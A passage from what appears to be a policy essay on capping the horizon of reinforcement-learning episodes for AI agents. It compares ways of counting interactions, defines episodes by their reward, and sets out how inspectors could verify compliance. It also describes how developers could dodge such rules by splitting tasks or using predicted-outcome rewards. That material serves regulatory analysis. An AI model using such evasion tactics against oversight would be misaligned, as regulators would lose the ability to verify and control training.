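Another approach is to count only actions that change something the model can use or affect later, such as a file, a shopping basket or an account balance. Running a calculation wouldn't count, but sending forty emails would count as forty changes, even if one script sent them all.

In the prime-number repair, the agent creates a file, pastes in the script and corrects the loop. Counting only these file changes lowers the count from five to three. The difference could be much larger for long repairs, since an agent may use thirty commands to read files and run tests before it edits a line. A limit would have to be very low to stop such an agent from learning.

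This approach also misses agents that only read. A web-research agent can run hundreds of searches, and get better at choosing the next one, without changing anything. The table compares the counts, assuming the regulator does not accept terminals as sealed tools.

| Episode | Every informative reply | Sealed tools exempt | Lasting changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prime problem with two Python calls | 2 | 0 | 0 |
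| A 96,000-token answer in 23 chunks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The prime-number repair | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Ten web searches | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| One script that sends forty emails | 1 | 1 | 40 |

The law would have to define "change", because editing forty lines could count as forty changes or as one new version of a file. "Lasting" is also hard to define, because developers usually delete a training sandbox when the episode ends. The rule has to cover changes that outlast the call that made them, even if they are deleted with the sandbox. It would then cover a file where a mathematics model stores an intermediate result, unless the regulator exempted that as well.

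The inspector couldn't check this count from logs of tool calls alone. They would also need a record of what each call changed, such as copies of the file system before and after the call, along with any messages sent and any changes to simulated accounts.

Keeping all of that for every episode could take a lot of storage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss having inspectors re-run part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust. Inspectors could check a sample of episodes this way, replaying the recorded commands in a fresh sandbox and counting the changes. Replaying should work well for a fixed set of files but poorly for live websites, which may have changed since the original run.

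### Defining an episode by its reward

Neither of those repairs stops a developer from splitting one task into ten. To prevent this, the law could define an episode as all the model's work that counts toward the same reward. All 23 chunks of a Delethink answer would belong to one episode, because the reward depends on the answer they produce together. Six dependent shopping sessions would also be one episode if a single reward covered them all, as would the work of several sub-agents trained on a shared result.

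The law should join pieces of work into one episode only when they contribute to the same graded result. If it joined everything affecting the same update, it would treat sixteen GRPO attempts at one problem as one episode, because GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. At 2.7 calls per attempt, that episode would have 43 interactions.

This definition excludes chunked reasoning, because the resets bring in no outside information. It still covers mathematics with Python calls unless the regulator also exempts sealed tools. Developers can get around it by rewarding each piece of a task separately. According to Zhang and colleagues, some provers already divide a theorem into subgoals and check each one with Lean, because frequent feedback makes training easier. A developer could likewise give an agent separate rewards for reproducing a bug, finding the faulty line and fixing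 it.

Separate rewards shorten the reward horizon only if each reward depends on its own piece alone. Carlsmith worries about grading short episodes on predicted outcomes, and the developer could do this by grading each piece on the predicted chance that the whole repair will succeed. AlphaProof already guides its search with a network that estimates how many steps remain in a proof. If a similar estimate were used as the reward, ten formally separate episodes would still train the model towards one distant result.

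The regulator could close part of this gap by also joining pieces when one starts from files or a summary left by another. That would join the eight linked proof attempts, but it could also join two engineers' unrelated tasks in the same repository, so the inspector would have to judge whether the later piece continued the earlier one.

To apply any version of the rule, the inspector needs the code that calculates the reward, and a label linking each stored piece of text to its reward and to the piece before it. Watching the chips from outside is unlikely to reveal either. Scher and Thiergart think that if a government were determined to hide a violation, it would be hard to tell even broad types of work apart by power use, though temporary access to the code would help. They focus on pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, and say that agreements may later need to cover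 post-training, which includes most of the reinforcement learning discussed here.

The inspector needs honest records of declared runs and also needs to check that there are no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues list this second check, but they limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Shang and colleagues trained their model on 64 chips within a week, so a developer could run agent training far below the scale those methods are meant for.

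AlphaProof can train while someone is using it. For the hardest problems, it generates variants and does a separate round of reinforcement learning on them, which raised its success rates on two benchmarks by about 15 percentage points compared with a long search. An inspector who checked only the developer's original run would miss these later episodes.
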